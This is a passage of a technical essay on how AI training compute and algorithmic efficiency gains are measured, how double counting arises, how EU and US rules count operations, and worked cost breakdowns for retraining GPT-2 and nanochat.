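| 8-bit arithmetic doubles the useful rate | 2× | 2× if the analyst knows the format, otherwise none |
| New chips have twice the peak | 2× | 2× |
| A better recipe needs half the FLOPs | none | none |

The FLOP count is correct in every row. It includes all throughput gains as compute growth, whether they came from chips, number formats or software. The hardware estimate misses throughput gains from software unless the analyst updates the utilization figure. Neither method includes FLOP-efficiency gains, because both measure physical FLOPs.

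Knowing the number format used in training can make a throughput estimate worse, because utilization guesses from 16-bit runs don't carry over to formats with a higher peak. Meta reports 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained with 8-bit arithmetic. If the chips were H100s, an analyst who assumed 40 percent utilization would estimate 396 trillion if they wrongly took the training to be 16-bit, but 792 trillion if they used the correct format.

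Epoch AI gives its training compute estimates rough 90 percent intervals. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4's, within a factor of 31. Typical uncertainty about hardware utilization is within a factor of 3.

When developers disclose very little, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate how much compute a given score would normally take. This method counts FLOP-efficiency gains as additional compute. If a laboratory halves the FLOPs needed to reach a given score, its model scores higher than expected for its compute, and the resulting compute estimate is too high. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency, and it excludes these estimates from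 studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

### Fivefold growth and where it comes from

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Growth is a little slower in trends that start earlier and cover more kinds of models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models, and Epoch AI has since put it at 4.4-fold.

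To explain the growth, Epoch AI examined 63 models from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. It fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the peak throughput of each chip. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
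| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Higher peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

The factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in these models' compute, because the available information differs by model. Among the five largest models of each period, using more chips accounts for 48 percent of the growth. The table describes this older sample, and the shares may differ for the current fivefold rate.

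The last row reflects changes in number format as well as faster chips. Epoch AI uses the peak throughput for the format each developer reported. If the format is unknown, it assumes 16-bit tensor arithmetic on chips that support it. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth rate from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start captures more of the move from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores. Later moves to 8 bits count only when developers disclose them.

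The table omits utilization because Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. Among those models, utilization grew about 1.1-fold a year (90 percent interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for about 7 percent of the growth. That rate is consistent with the rise of 12 to 19 percent a year between Megatron-LM's 512-chip run and Llama 3.1.

The cost identity gives another way to divide the growth, since it implies that compute equals spending × price-performance × utilization. *Trends in AI* reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.49 for price-performance gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. By this calculation, about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper computing. The agreement is partly luck, since the trends cover different years and the calculation leaves out utilization. The split is also consistent with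 the table, because both more chips and longer runs cost more money.

Longer training runs can't keep adding as much to compute growth. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense because a developer that waited could start with better chips and training methods. On current trends, frontier runs reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing, all else equal, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but that would require building or connecting larger clusters.

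### How laws count operations

Legal rules also have to specify what counts as an operation. The EU AI Act's threshold, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, is 10^25 floating-point operations. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act's definition of such an operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The definition doesn't mention the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Epoch AI's database also counts them equally.

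The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the threshold. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and other work that improves capabilities. They can calculate operations from the architecture or estimate them from hardware use. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* adds that the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent, and that providers have two weeks to notify the Commission after meeting the threshold.

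That margin is narrower than some of the errors described above. A provider that multiplied chip time by the H100's sparse peak would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs for a run of 6 × 10^24 and notify the Commission unnecessarily. With full recomputation, a hardware estimate that uses HFU is a third higher than one that uses MFU, so this choice alone can change the estimate by more than 30 percent. However, providers know their own utilization and can avoid most of the guesswork that outside analysts face.

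US export controls apply to chips rather than training runs. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Epoch AI's newest price-performance series uses the same bit-weighted peak. The rules count only dense rates and take a chip's highest score across its number formats. The October 2023 version set its main threshold at 4,800. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and an H100 scores about 15,800.

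The two approaches differ when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Suppose a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOPs would take 100 days in 16 bits, and 8-bit arithmetic makes the cluster 1.54 times as fast, as in the earlier FP8 example. The developer can train the same model on the same tokens and finish early, or use all 100 days to train on more tokens. The middle row shows a hypothetical rule that applies TPP's weighting to a training run, with 16-bit operations as the unit.

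| Counting rule | Same model and tokens in 8 bits | Same chips for 100 days in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: FLOPs | 8 × 10^24 | 1.23 × 10^25, above the threshold |
| Hypothetical: FLOPs weighted by bits | 4 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| US export controls: TPP of each chip | no change | no change |

The unweighted count is more accurate for judging what a model can do. If coarser rounding raises required FLOPs by 5 percent, the longer 8-bit run is worth about 1.17 × 10^25 FLOPs of 16-bit training. The EU's count is slightly above this figure, while the weighted count is only about half of it. Even with the 35 percent penalty estimated for some 4-bit runs, a 4-bit operation would be worth about three quarters of a 16-bit one, rather than the quarter implied by the weighted count.

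For chips, the weighting has a practical advantage, because a manufacturer can't change a chip's score just by quoting its peak in a shorter format. But two chips can have the same TPP even if only one has 8-bit circuits, and a developer with a stable FP8 recipe would train about 1.5 times as fast on that one.

Neither rule adjusts automatically for FLOP-efficiency gains. Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability for other reasons too. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, points out that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and post-training, which can improve a model by amounts that the old relationship between compute and capability doesn't predict.

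Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect technological developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let equally capable models fall below a FLOP threshold, while more developers can afford to cross it as hardware becomes more efficient.

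## How one gain comes to be counted twice, or not at all

An estimate of AI progress usually multiplies several growth factors, such as the growth in training compute and the fall in required FLOPs, and different people have measured these factors in different ways. The product is right only if each gain enters exactly one factor. The estimate counts a gain twice if two factors include it, and omits the gain if none does. These mistakes are easy to miss because each factor can be correct on its own.

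### Utilization lost and won back

Byrnes gives a simple case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He imagines that Anthropic trains at 60 percent utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has new communication problems, so utilization drops to 40 percent, and the engineers work until it is back at 60. Suppose the number of chips doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s:

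| | Chips | Utilization | Useful FLOP/s | Relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000 | 60% | 6 × 10^17 | 1 |
| After the purchase | 2,000 | 40% | 8 × 10^17 | 1.33 |
| After the repair | 2,000 | 60% | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2 |

The engineers made the cluster 1.5 times as fast and could fairly report a 1.5-fold gain. But an analyst who multiplies that gain by the twofold growth in compute gets 3, although the cluster does only twice as much useful arithmetic as before and the training recipe hasn't changed. The twofold growth already includes the speedup, without which compute would have grown only 1.33-fold.

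The correct entries are 2 for chips, 1 for utilization and 1 for required FLOPs. To show the engineers' work, an account can list both the drop in utilization and the recovery, since 2 × 0.67 × 1.5 is still about 2. Listing only the recovery overstates the gain, and the error compounds. If this happened with five successive clusters, the five recoveries would multiply to 7.6, even though utilization would be no higher than at the start.

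### One number format, entered as hardware and as software

In Byrnes's second example, Anthropic buys a new chip that supports a shorter number format. Its staff then get training to work in that format with little loss of quality, and the price of training falls by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic might call this a 1.3-fold algorithmic gain, while an outsider would see a chip with more peak FLOP/s per dollar.

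Whether the two entries overlap depends on which hardware series the outsider uses. Suppose the old chip has no 8-bit circuits. The new chip rents for the same price and has the same 16-bit peak, but it can also run 8-bit arithmetic at twice that rate.

| Hardware series | Hardware gain | Second entry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest peak in any format | 2 | 1.3, as software | 2.6 |
| Highest peak in any format | 2 | 0.65, as utilization | 1.3 |
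| 16-bit peak | 1 | 1.3, as software | 1.3 |

Only the first row is wrong. In the second row, the run uses a smaller share of a higher peak, as in the earlier FP8 example. In the third, the hardware series doesn't include the new format, so the whole gain counts as software.

Epoch AI's trend in 16-bit peak rates can therefore be combined with a separate software entry for shorter formats without counting the same gain twice, but a trend built from vendors' headline figures can't. The newest price-performance series multiplies each peak by the number of bits, so it would also show no gain for this chip. It would show a gain for the GB300, whose 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak, so a software entry for 4-bit training on that chip would partly repeat what the series already includes.

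### Amodei's compute multipliers

Byrnes offers both examples as guesses about how Dario Amodei arrived at his estimate of algorithmic progress. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* describes innovations as "compute multipliers" and defines them in dollars. A twofold multiplier lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The multiplier can come from a better architecture or from running the model more efficiently on the chips, and Amodei adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He says companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10.

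To estimate the total, Amodei starts from 1.68-fold a year, the yearly equivalent of Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving for image classifiers. He says progress has probably sped up a lot since then and that the old figure leaves out efficiency and hardware. He guesses the current rate is about 4-fold a year.

Byrnes thinks this is much too high. Four-fold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold, and he thinks any fair reading of the essay implies at least 3,000-fold. But he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, probably account for less than a factor of 10. He doubts that better data and longer texts can explain the difference. That leaves optimizations for particular chips and clusters, which can yield only limited gains, so he suspects that Amodei counts some of them twice.

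Byrnes's argument has two weak points. First, Amodei's 4-fold figure is a guess about the rate in early 2025, and he says that the rate has risen. Byrnes considers this but thinks it too charitable to read Amodei as meaning that the past rate was much lower. Second, Byrnes leaves ordinary hardware progress off his list of what could make up the 3,000, although the essay includes it. If price-performance doubles every two years, it improves 11-fold in seven years, which cuts the 3,000 to about 270.

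The remaining factor is smaller still if the yearly rate rose gradually. Suppose the rate was about 2.4 until 2020 (1.68 × 1.41, where 1.41 is the hardware gain) and then climbed steadily to 4 by 2025. The total gain over seven years would be about 1,500, or 140 without hardware. Byrnes's guesses of 10 for the learning algorithm and 3 for optimizations would account for a factor of 30, leaving a factor of about 5 for data and longer texts. This history is invented, but it shows that the 4-fold guess doesn't require double counting.

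Amodei's essay uses the 4-fold rate as the rate at which the cost of a given quality falls, and it also never multiplies that rate by growth in compute. He uses it to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was no surprise. He reasons that a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost 3 to 4 times less to train, and that because DeepSeek-V3 was about a factor of 2 worse on the scaling curve, a cost about 8 times lower would be on trend. A cost measure can include gains from chips, utilization and recipes, since all of them make training cheaper.

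The error appears when someone combines the 4-fold rate with the wrong kind of growth. Using the figures from the previous section, with spending up 3.5-fold a year and price-performance up 1.49-fold:

| Calculation | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Spending (3.5) × cost multiplier (4) | 14 |
| Physical compute (5.2) × cost multiplier (4) | 21 |
| Physical compute (5.2) × cost multiplier without hardware (4 / 1.49) | 14 |

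In the middle row, cheaper chips are counted twice. Readers of Amodei's essay come close to this mistake when they treat his figure as a measure of FLOPs. Anson Ho's newsletter essay for Epoch AI cites the figure as agreeing with estimates of the fall in required FLOPs. Analysts multiply those estimates by physical compute to get effective compute. If Amodei's 4-fold guess includes hardware gains, it supports a software rate of at most about 2.7-fold a year, because some of what is left after removing those gains may be better utilization.

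Josephson also compares his team's results with Amodei's multipliers, and when he quotes Amodei he changes "CM's" to "compute-equivalent multipliers". That phrase suggests a saving in FLOPs, and Josephson's team did measure gains by training steps. A kernel that makes training 1.2 times as fast would count as a small multiplier for Amodei but score 1.0 on Josephson's measure.

### What FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain can multiply

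Sanderson, Josephson and colleagues tested the FlashAttention kernel. They take training compute to be proportional to active parameters multiplied by training steps. FlashAttention changes neither, so they give it a formal compute-equivalent gain of 1 and separately report a practical speedup of 2- to 4-fold.

They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. For each technique, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the model needed to match the final loss of a baseline without it. They also timed the FlashAttention runs.

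| | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Training time without FlashAttention | 106 minutes | 484 minutes |
| Training time with FlashAttention | 83 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Speedup | 1.28 | 1.51 |

The 1.063 means the smaller model reached the target after about 47,000 steps. That figure is probably noise, because the two runs' best losses differed by only 0.005 and FlashAttention computes the same attention as the standard method.

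How an analyst counted physical compute determines which of the two figures they can multiply it by. Suppose the team had used the time it saved on the larger model to train on more text. The faster kernel would process 1.51 times as many tokens in 484 minutes.

| How the analyst counts compute | Growth in compute | Gain credited to FlashAttention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From parameters and tokens | 1.51 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
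| From chip time and a fixed utilization | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| From parameters and tokens | 1.51 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| From chip time and a fixed utilization | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are correct. The third counts the speedup twice, and the fourth omits it. The same pair of published numbers can produce any of the four.

This also affects the combined gain of 3.5 that Josephson quotes for layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention. The other two techniques, tested separately, had gains of 1.84 and 1.87 on the small model, which multiply to 3.4. FlashAttention therefore contributed almost nothing to the 3.5, and the figure doesn't include the time it saved. On the larger model, the combined gain was only 1.8.

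Sanderson and colleagues don't apply their distinction consistently. They kept FlashAttention's speedup out of its compute-equivalent gain, but the top of their range for mixture-of-experts models, 11, is a ratio of GPU-hours between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. They acknowledge that the two runs also differed in their GPUs and other techniques. A ratio of GPU-hours equals a ratio of FLOPs only if the chips in both runs did the same amount of useful arithmetic per hour. An analyst can safely combine the GPU-hour ratio with growth in chip-hours, but needs to check that condition before combining it with growth in FLOPs.

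### Dividing falling prices by hardware progress

Some researchers start from a total, such as the fall in the price of using a model, remove the parts they can measure, and attribute the rest, the residual, to algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the cost of running benchmarks. Its figures concern inference, but other researchers have used them in estimates of overall efficiency.

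They collected the lowest available price per token for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. Keeping only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and price, they fitted the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date to estimate the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score. To limit the effect of profit margins, they made a separate estimate for open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep prices near cost.

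Among these models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 4.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues got 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which they summarise as about 3-fold a year. They describe this as the reduction in the computational operations needed for a task.

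The calculation can't isolate operations. The price of an answer is roughly

price = markup × FLOPs per answer / (p × u)

where p is again peak FLOPs per dollar and u is the utilization of the chips that serve the model. Removing the trend in p leaves the fall in FLOPs per answer, the rise in u and the fall in the markup, all multiplied together. The residual therefore contains:

- Smaller or sparser models that reach the same score, and models that need fewer tokens to do so. Gundlach and colleagues include better training data and distillation here on purpose.
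- Better use of the serving chips, through faster kernels or by handling more requests at once.
- Shorter number formats, unless the hardware series already includes them.
- Thinner margins for the companies that run the models.
- Any difference between the hardware series and what those companies pay, for example because chip rents fell faster than chip prices.

Suppose that in one year the price falls 4.6-fold and hardware improves 1.3-fold. Serving utilization rises by 20 percent, a shorter number format makes the chips 1.3 times as fast, and the markup falls by 15 percent. Dividing the price drop by the hardware gain leaves a residual of 4.6 / 1.3, or about 3.5. But FLOPs per answer fall only 1.9-fold, and the rest of the residual comes from the changes in utilization, number format and markup. These inputs are invented, since providers publish little about any of them.

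Gundlach and colleagues try to estimate the effect of margins by dividing the price decline for closed models by the decline for open ones. Their tables give figures for all models together rather than for closed ones alone. Dividing the all-model figures by the open-model figures gives a ratio of 1.15 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics problems. A company charges the same price per token whichever test its model takes, so such a large gap between the two results suggests that the ratio reflects more than margins.

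The result also depends on which models are included. Across all the open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improved, so the residual would be a decline in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues say that many of those models were built for other purposes, such as speed. Even the preferred estimate of 3.2 has a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

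The hardware adjustment contains a small error. The study cites Rahman's finding that performance per dollar rises about 30 percent a year, so it should divide by 1.3. Instead it multiplies by 0.7, as if the cost of a given performance fell by 30 percent a year, which is the same as dividing by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5 on GPQA-Diamond, and using Epoch AI's newest growth rate of 49 percent would give 3.1.

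Differences of this size can matter when the residual is used in another calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. One condition is that efficiency grows faster than research staff. Tadepalli's main estimate of efficiency growth is the 3.2-fold residual, treated as a fall in the inference compute needed for a fixed score. Pooling it with three estimates based on training gives 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.07 times the growth in staff, so the condition holds, but it would fail if the pooled rate were more than about 6 percent too high.

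Only some of the residual belongs in that model. On a fixed stock of chips, better utilization yields more research, as does a shorter number format that the chips already support, but thinner margins and formats that require new chips do not. The training-based estimates have the opposite problem, because they count FLOPs and leave out utilization. Tadepalli says that training efficiency isn't the relevant quantity and uses it only because the price data are thin. In the analysis, the rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether such an acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs combined.

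### Gains that neither series records

Analysts often make the opposite error, omitting a gain, when they estimate the falling cost of training from two separate trends. Studies of algorithms measure the fall in F, and studies of hardware measure the rise in p. Cost is F / (p × u), so combining only these two trends omits any gain in u.

Between Megatron-LM's 512-chip run in 2019 and Llama 3.1's run on 16,384 chips in 2024, utilization rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. If price-performance doubled every two years, it would have risen 5.7-fold over the same five years. The useful arithmetic a dollar buys would then have grown 10- to 14-fold, about twice as much as from the hardware trend alone.

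The effect on total progress is smaller. If F fell threefold a year, it fell 243-fold over the period, and utilization would account for only 8 to 11 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rise in utilization came before 2023, so an estimate that covers only recent years would miss less of it. An estimate based on training compute avoids the problem if the compute is calculated from parameters and tokens, because that count includes only FLOPs the chips delivered.

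Gains from shorter number formats can go uncounted in the same way. If the hardware series uses peak 16-bit throughput, neither series includes the 1.47-fold gain in the FP8 example.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) has a similar gap. Lu separates "logical compute", the work a model's mathematics requires, from the energy needed to carry it out, and projects progress from how often the work done per joule doubles. One of the projected curves uses Hernandez and Brown's rate of 0.75 doublings a year. But that rate measures only the reduction in operations, not energy use, so it excludes gains from chips or utilization. If chips also improved at 0.5 doublings a year, which Lu takes as a Moore's Law pace, the combined rate would be 1.25 doublings a year, and the gain over five years would be 76-fold instead of 13-fold. Lu cautions that efficiency rates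 taken from different measures aren't directly comparable.

### Giving each gain one entry

Most of these errors come from multiplying a starting quantity by a gain it already includes. The remedy is to decide first whether the account starts from training FLOPs, chip-hours or dollars, and then to multiply only by the gains that quantity does not include.

| Gain | Starting from training FLOPs | Starting from chip-hours | Starting from dollars |
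|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe that needs fewer FLOPs | multiply | multiply | multiply |
| Higher utilization | already included | multiply | multiply |
| A faster number format | already included | multiply | multiply |
| A chip with a higher peak | already included | multiply | multiply by the rise in peak per dollar |
| Lower rent for the same chip | already included | already included | multiply |

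The unit of compute also has to stay fixed. Lu measures compute against a dense model trained in a single number format, and warns that engineering gains can otherwise disappear when compute is redefined. An account can use either Lu's unit or the FLOPs a run performs, but not both. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model needs a third of the FLOPs of a dense one, as in the *OLMoE* comparison. Measured against the dense model, its run already counts as three times its actual FLOPs. Applying a compute-equivalent gain of 3 to that figure would count the gain twice and give nine times the actual FLOPs.

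Each entry should be the measured change in one term of the cost identity between the same two dates. A new format or chip often changes several terms, and each change should have its own entry, including any losses. When two changes produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains, the combined gain should appear only once, however the credit is assigned.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run raises its budget from $2 million to $4 million and replaces its chips. The new chips have 1.5 times the peak 16-bit throughput per dollar, and training in 8 bits doubles that peak. Utilization falls from 25 percent of the old peak to 20 percent of the new one. A better training recipe halves the required FLOPs, but the coarser rounding in 8-bit training adds 5 percent.

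| Entry | Change |
|---|---|
| Spending | 2.0 |
| Peak FLOPs per dollar | 3.0 |
| Utilization | 0.8 |
| FLOP-efficiency (2 / 1.05) | 1.9 |
| Effective compute | 9.1 |

The developer can check these entries by training to the old target loss on the new chips. The last three entries multiply to 4.6, so a run that used to cost $2 million should now cost about $440,000. If the developer had counted the 1.6-fold speedup from 8-bit training twice, by also listing it as a software gain, the predicted cost would be about $270,000 and the actual bill would be higher.

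## Two worked accounts: retraining GPT-2 and the NanoGPT speedrun

The same check can be done with real numbers when an old model is cheap enough to retrain. The best-documented case is GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, matched its quality in 2024 and again in 2026. Since 2024, entrants in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, have also been cutting the training time of the smallest GPT-2. The chips, hours and rental prices are public for all of these runs, but OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. How much credit goes to fewer FLOPs and how much to better utilization depends largely on that number.

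### The 2024 replication

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates the cost of the original run from list prices. Assuming 32 TPU v3 units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, he gets $43,008. Each unit was a board with four of Google's chips. *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the replication took 24 hours on one eight-H100 server at $28 an hour, for a total of $672. By these figures, the cost fell 64-fold in five years.

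In the newsletter essay *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach, who led the Gundlach et al. studies discussed earlier, breaks this fall in cost into its sources. He starts from $50,000, the top of his range for the 2019 cost, and divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOPs, which leaves about $1,670. He puts the remaining gap to $672 at roughly 2.25-fold and attributes it to better utilization and other gains that don't reduce FLOPs. The gap is actually 2.5-fold starting from $50,000 and 2.1-fold starting from $43,000, so his figure lies between the two.

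The hardware factor needs a larger correction. The figure of 11 comes from comparing peak FLOP/s per dollar for a TPU v3 unit (420 trillion FLOP/s at $8 an hour) and an H100 (1,979 trillion FLOP/s at $3.44 an hour). But 1,979 trillion is the H100's sparse 16-bit peak, which ordinary training can't use. With the dense peak of 989 trillion and the $3.50 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid, a dollar bought 1.02 × 10^18 peak FLOPs in 2024, compared with 1.89 × 10^17 in 2019. This lowers the hardware factor to 5.4. Since the total is fixed at 64, the residual rises to about 4.0.

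The same result follows from the two utilization figures. Gundlach assumes that GPT-2 trained for 10 epochs and so processed 100 billion tokens, a number he takes from Karpathy. By the 6ND rule, that is 9 × 10^20 FLOPs. The 32 units could have performed 8.1 × 10^21 FLOPs in 168 hours at their peak rate, so MFU was 11 percent. A run that needed a third of the FLOPs would have used 44 percent of the H100s' dense peak, four times as high a share.

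The number of epochs is uncertain, however. Epoch AI's database entry, which Gundlach reproduces, lists 12 as the most credible single value but uses 20 as an average over the possibilities. At 20 epochs, GPT-2 would have processed about 213 billion tokens, using 1.9 × 10^21 FLOPs. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published rental prices, hours and peaks.

| | Gundlach's split | Dense peak, 10 epochs | Dense peak, 20 epochs |
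|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOPs per dollar | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Required FLOPs | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Utilization | 2.25 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Total fall in cost | 68 | 64 | 64 |
| Implied MFU in 2019 | – | 11% | 24% |
| Implied MFU in 2024 | – | 44% | 44% |

If the original 2019 run trained for more epochs, it did more useful arithmetic in the same 168 hours, so its utilization was higher and its recipe more wasteful. Doubling the epochs therefore moves about a factor of two from utilization to required FLOPs and leaves the total unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the FLOP saving accounts for 26 percent of the fall in cost with 10 epochs and 45 percent with 20. Hardware's share is 40 percent in both cases, compared with 55 percent in the original split.

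Gundlach rejects 20 epochs because it makes the residual smaller than 1, as if utilization had got worse. This happens because the hardware factor of 11 is based on the sparse peak. Combined with a FLOP factor of 6.4, it leaves no gain to attribute to utilization, whereas the dense peak leaves a factor of 1.9. Twenty epochs may be the better guess, since Megatron-LM's 512-chip run of the same year reached an MFU of 17 to 23 percent. That is much closer to the 24 percent implied by 20 epochs than to the 11 percent implied by fewer epochs. Another paper in Epoch AI's entry allows for 100 epochs, but that would have taken 9.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, more than the hardware could perform at its peak.

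The FLOP factor has its own weakness, because it depends on what counts as equal quality. Both models have about 1.5 billion parameters, so the whole saving comes from training on fewer tokens. Karpathy's model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage, after fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Gundlach notes that this text may simply resemble HellaSwag more than GPT-2's training text did. He also suspects that much of the waste in GPT-2's training came from repeating the same pages, which OpenAI could have avoided by collecting more text of the same kind. He estimates that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, gives a 2- to 4-fold gain.

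### Nanochat

In January 2026 Karpathy repeated the exercise with nanochat, a small codebase that covers every stage of building a chatbot. Its model beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 evaluations, after 3.04 hours on eight H100s. At about $3 per chip-hour, the run cost $73, 589 times less than the 2019 run. Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year.

With the H100's dense peak and the lower rent, price-performance is 6.3 times that of 2019. Dividing 589 by 6.3 leaves a factor of 94 for fewer FLOPs and better utilization together. Separating those two requires the run's number format and FLOP count, which are both in a copy of nanochat's documentation hosted by Mintlify. The switch that turns on 8-bit arithmetic first appears in a run of 2 February and isn't in the January run's command, so the January run used 16-bit arithmetic and the dense 16-bit peak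 is the right one. According to the log, the run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOPs in 10,949 seconds, which is an MFU of 50 percent.

The logged count is more reliable than one calculated from the model's size. According to Wang (2026), about 55 percent of the parameters in *Nanochat* are value embeddings, which are tables where the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. Lookups take no multiplication, so applying the 6ND rule to all the parameters would more than double the count. As a check, dividing the logged count by the run's 8.8 billion tokens (16,704 steps of about 524,000 tokens) gives 4.9 billion FLOPs per token, the same as for a plain network with 820 million active parameters. Compared with GPT-2 at 10 epochs, nanochat did 1.8 times less arithmetic per token and processed 11 times fewer tokens.

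In his post, Byrnes guesses how the same 600-fold fall splits up. The first two columns of figures below are again calculated from the published inputs.

| | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Required FLOPs | 21 | 44 | 40 |
| Utilization | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 589 | 589 | 600 |

The 40 in the last column multiplies two guesses from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 5-fold for the learning algorithm and 8-fold for better data. Byrnes wrote them down without checking details, but they fit well. His 2.5-fold gain from optimizations would be right if GPT-2 had trained for about 17 epochs. His hardware factor agrees with the rental prices, although it comes from a different source, Epoch AI's trend of 30 percent a year.

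We can't use the logs to check how he divides the 40 between algorithm and data, because nanochat changed the model and the training text together. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that varied them separately, and it also ranked data first.

Comparing Karpathy's two runs avoids the question of epochs. Both used eight H100s, and the training cost fell from $672 to $73, a factor of 9.2. Required FLOPs fell 6.9-fold, while MFU rose only 1.14-fold, from 44 to 50 percent, and the GPU rental rate fell 1.17-fold. The 6.9 is approximate because the earlier model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag and the later one matched it on CORE. Even so, utilization cannot have contributed much, because a run at 44 percent has much less room for improvement than the 2019 run had.

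Nanochat kept getting faster after January, mostly through changes that affect several terms at once. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic in February cut the time by only 4 percent, to 2.91 hours. According to the documentation, each 8-bit step is faster but the model learns slightly less from it. The February run also used a deeper network trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Three days later, doubling the batch to a million tokens cut the time to 2.76 hours. RepoPilot, a site that generates summaries of code repositories, lists a time of 1.65 hours for 14 March, after a change of training data. If that is right, better training data probably saved more time in those weeks than 8-bit arithmetic did.

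### The speedrun's rules and records

Karpathy says that many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. The speedrun grew out of llm.c, the software he used for the 2024 replication. In May 2024, llm.c trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes on eight A100s, for about $20 (Willison, 2024). The same run takes 45 minutes on eight H100s, which became the speedrun's baseline time.

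Contestants have to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large filtered collection of web pages. They all use eight H100s and the same training text, and the model may use only about 124 million parameters per token. They can change the architecture, the optimizer, the training schedule, the number format and the code. Because the chips and the text are fixed, a new record has to come from using fewer FLOPs or from getting more useful FLOP/s out of the same chips.

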